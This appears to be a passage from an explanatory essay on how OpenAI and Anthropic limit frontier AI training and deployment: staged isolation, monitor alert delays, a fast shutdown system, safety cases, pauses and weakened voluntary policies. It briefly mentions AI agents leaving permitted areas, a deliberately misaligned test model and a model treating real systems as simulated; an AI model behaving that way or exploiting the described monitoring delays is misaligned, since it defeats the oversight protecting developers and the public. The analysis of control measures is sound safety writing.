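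By November, OpenAI had divided its work into three stages, with a safety review between them. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company first trains and tests models in isolated environments, then lets employees use them for practical work, and finally releases them. During training, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet count on the models being aligned. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that in the second stage employees may give models access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure.

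The move to the second stage is a distribution shift. An agent trained only offline first uses the live internet when it starts working for employees, and its record in training can't show how it will behave there. OpenAI plans to rely more on alignment and system-level controls at that point, so the agent faces its least familiar conditions just as its isolation weakens. A small internal release is a reasonable way to handle this, provided someone can stop the agent quickly.

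In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity, and it gave staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the activity. An agent taking one action per second could take 3,600 actions in that hour. A newer system, Control Room, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests to the most advanced research models until it recovers. If the August targets still apply, nearly all of the remaining delay comes before the decision to intervene.

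OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally at the standard of a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜淑情 summarises the proposed procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody answers a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

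These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration. A dissenting report is useful because it gives someone the job of finding failures, but the critic and the people with the veto all work for the company.

### Competitive cost, voluntary rules and lost evidence

Limits are expensive and slow development. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, and it reports "great cost and delays" from its new security rules. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, though no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers this substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training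 of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company with a three-month lead would give up nearly half of it in a six-week delay.

This is a serious objection to limits that one company adopts alone, because a less careful rival can overtake it. InfoCom reports that OpenAI complained it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. But a pause can do less commercial harm than it seems if it stops a product that customers would have disliked, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-6.1 Astra as such a product. The delay did not visibly alarm Anthropic's investors either. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

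Shared limits would remove much of the competitive disadvantage. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival laboratories in September, but agreement might be hard to reach. By December, OpenAI was proposing common standards requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models passed set capability thresholds, though it left open who would enforce the standards. It also suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist acknowledged that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores and that the measure misses some improvements in reasoning.

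Companies can also weaken their own rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that early policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of the Preparedness Framework, dropped a promise to guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. According to Security Careers Help's *Anthropic abandons core AI safety promise*, which draws on a report in TIME, the company now commits to delaying development only if it considers itself the leader in AI and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant. The six-week delay shows that a company may do more than its policy requires, but nobody outside Anthropic could have required the delay.

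Law covers part of this gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) connects the company's practices to California's transparency law for advanced AI and to the European Union's code of practice. Amodei has called for stricter legislation that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety improves correspondingly. Until such rules exist, a deployment limit lasts only as long as the developer chooses to keep it.

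Finally, limits can prevent developers from learning about the failures they fear. A paused evaluation yields no results, and developers can't observe how a model would use the internet if it has no access. Simulated tests provide some of this evidence at little risk. Anthropic's deliberately misaligned model, for example, could attack only simulated systems. But a model that gets used to simulations may treat a real system as simulated, as Anthropic suspects happened in its own incidents.

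This objection is stronger against long or general pauses than against pauses that developers use to make testing safer. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research to the new secure environments first, so that this work could restart before the rest. Anthropic resumed its hacking evaluations after adding several layers of protection. It still allows internet access in some of these evaluations if it can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its permitted area.
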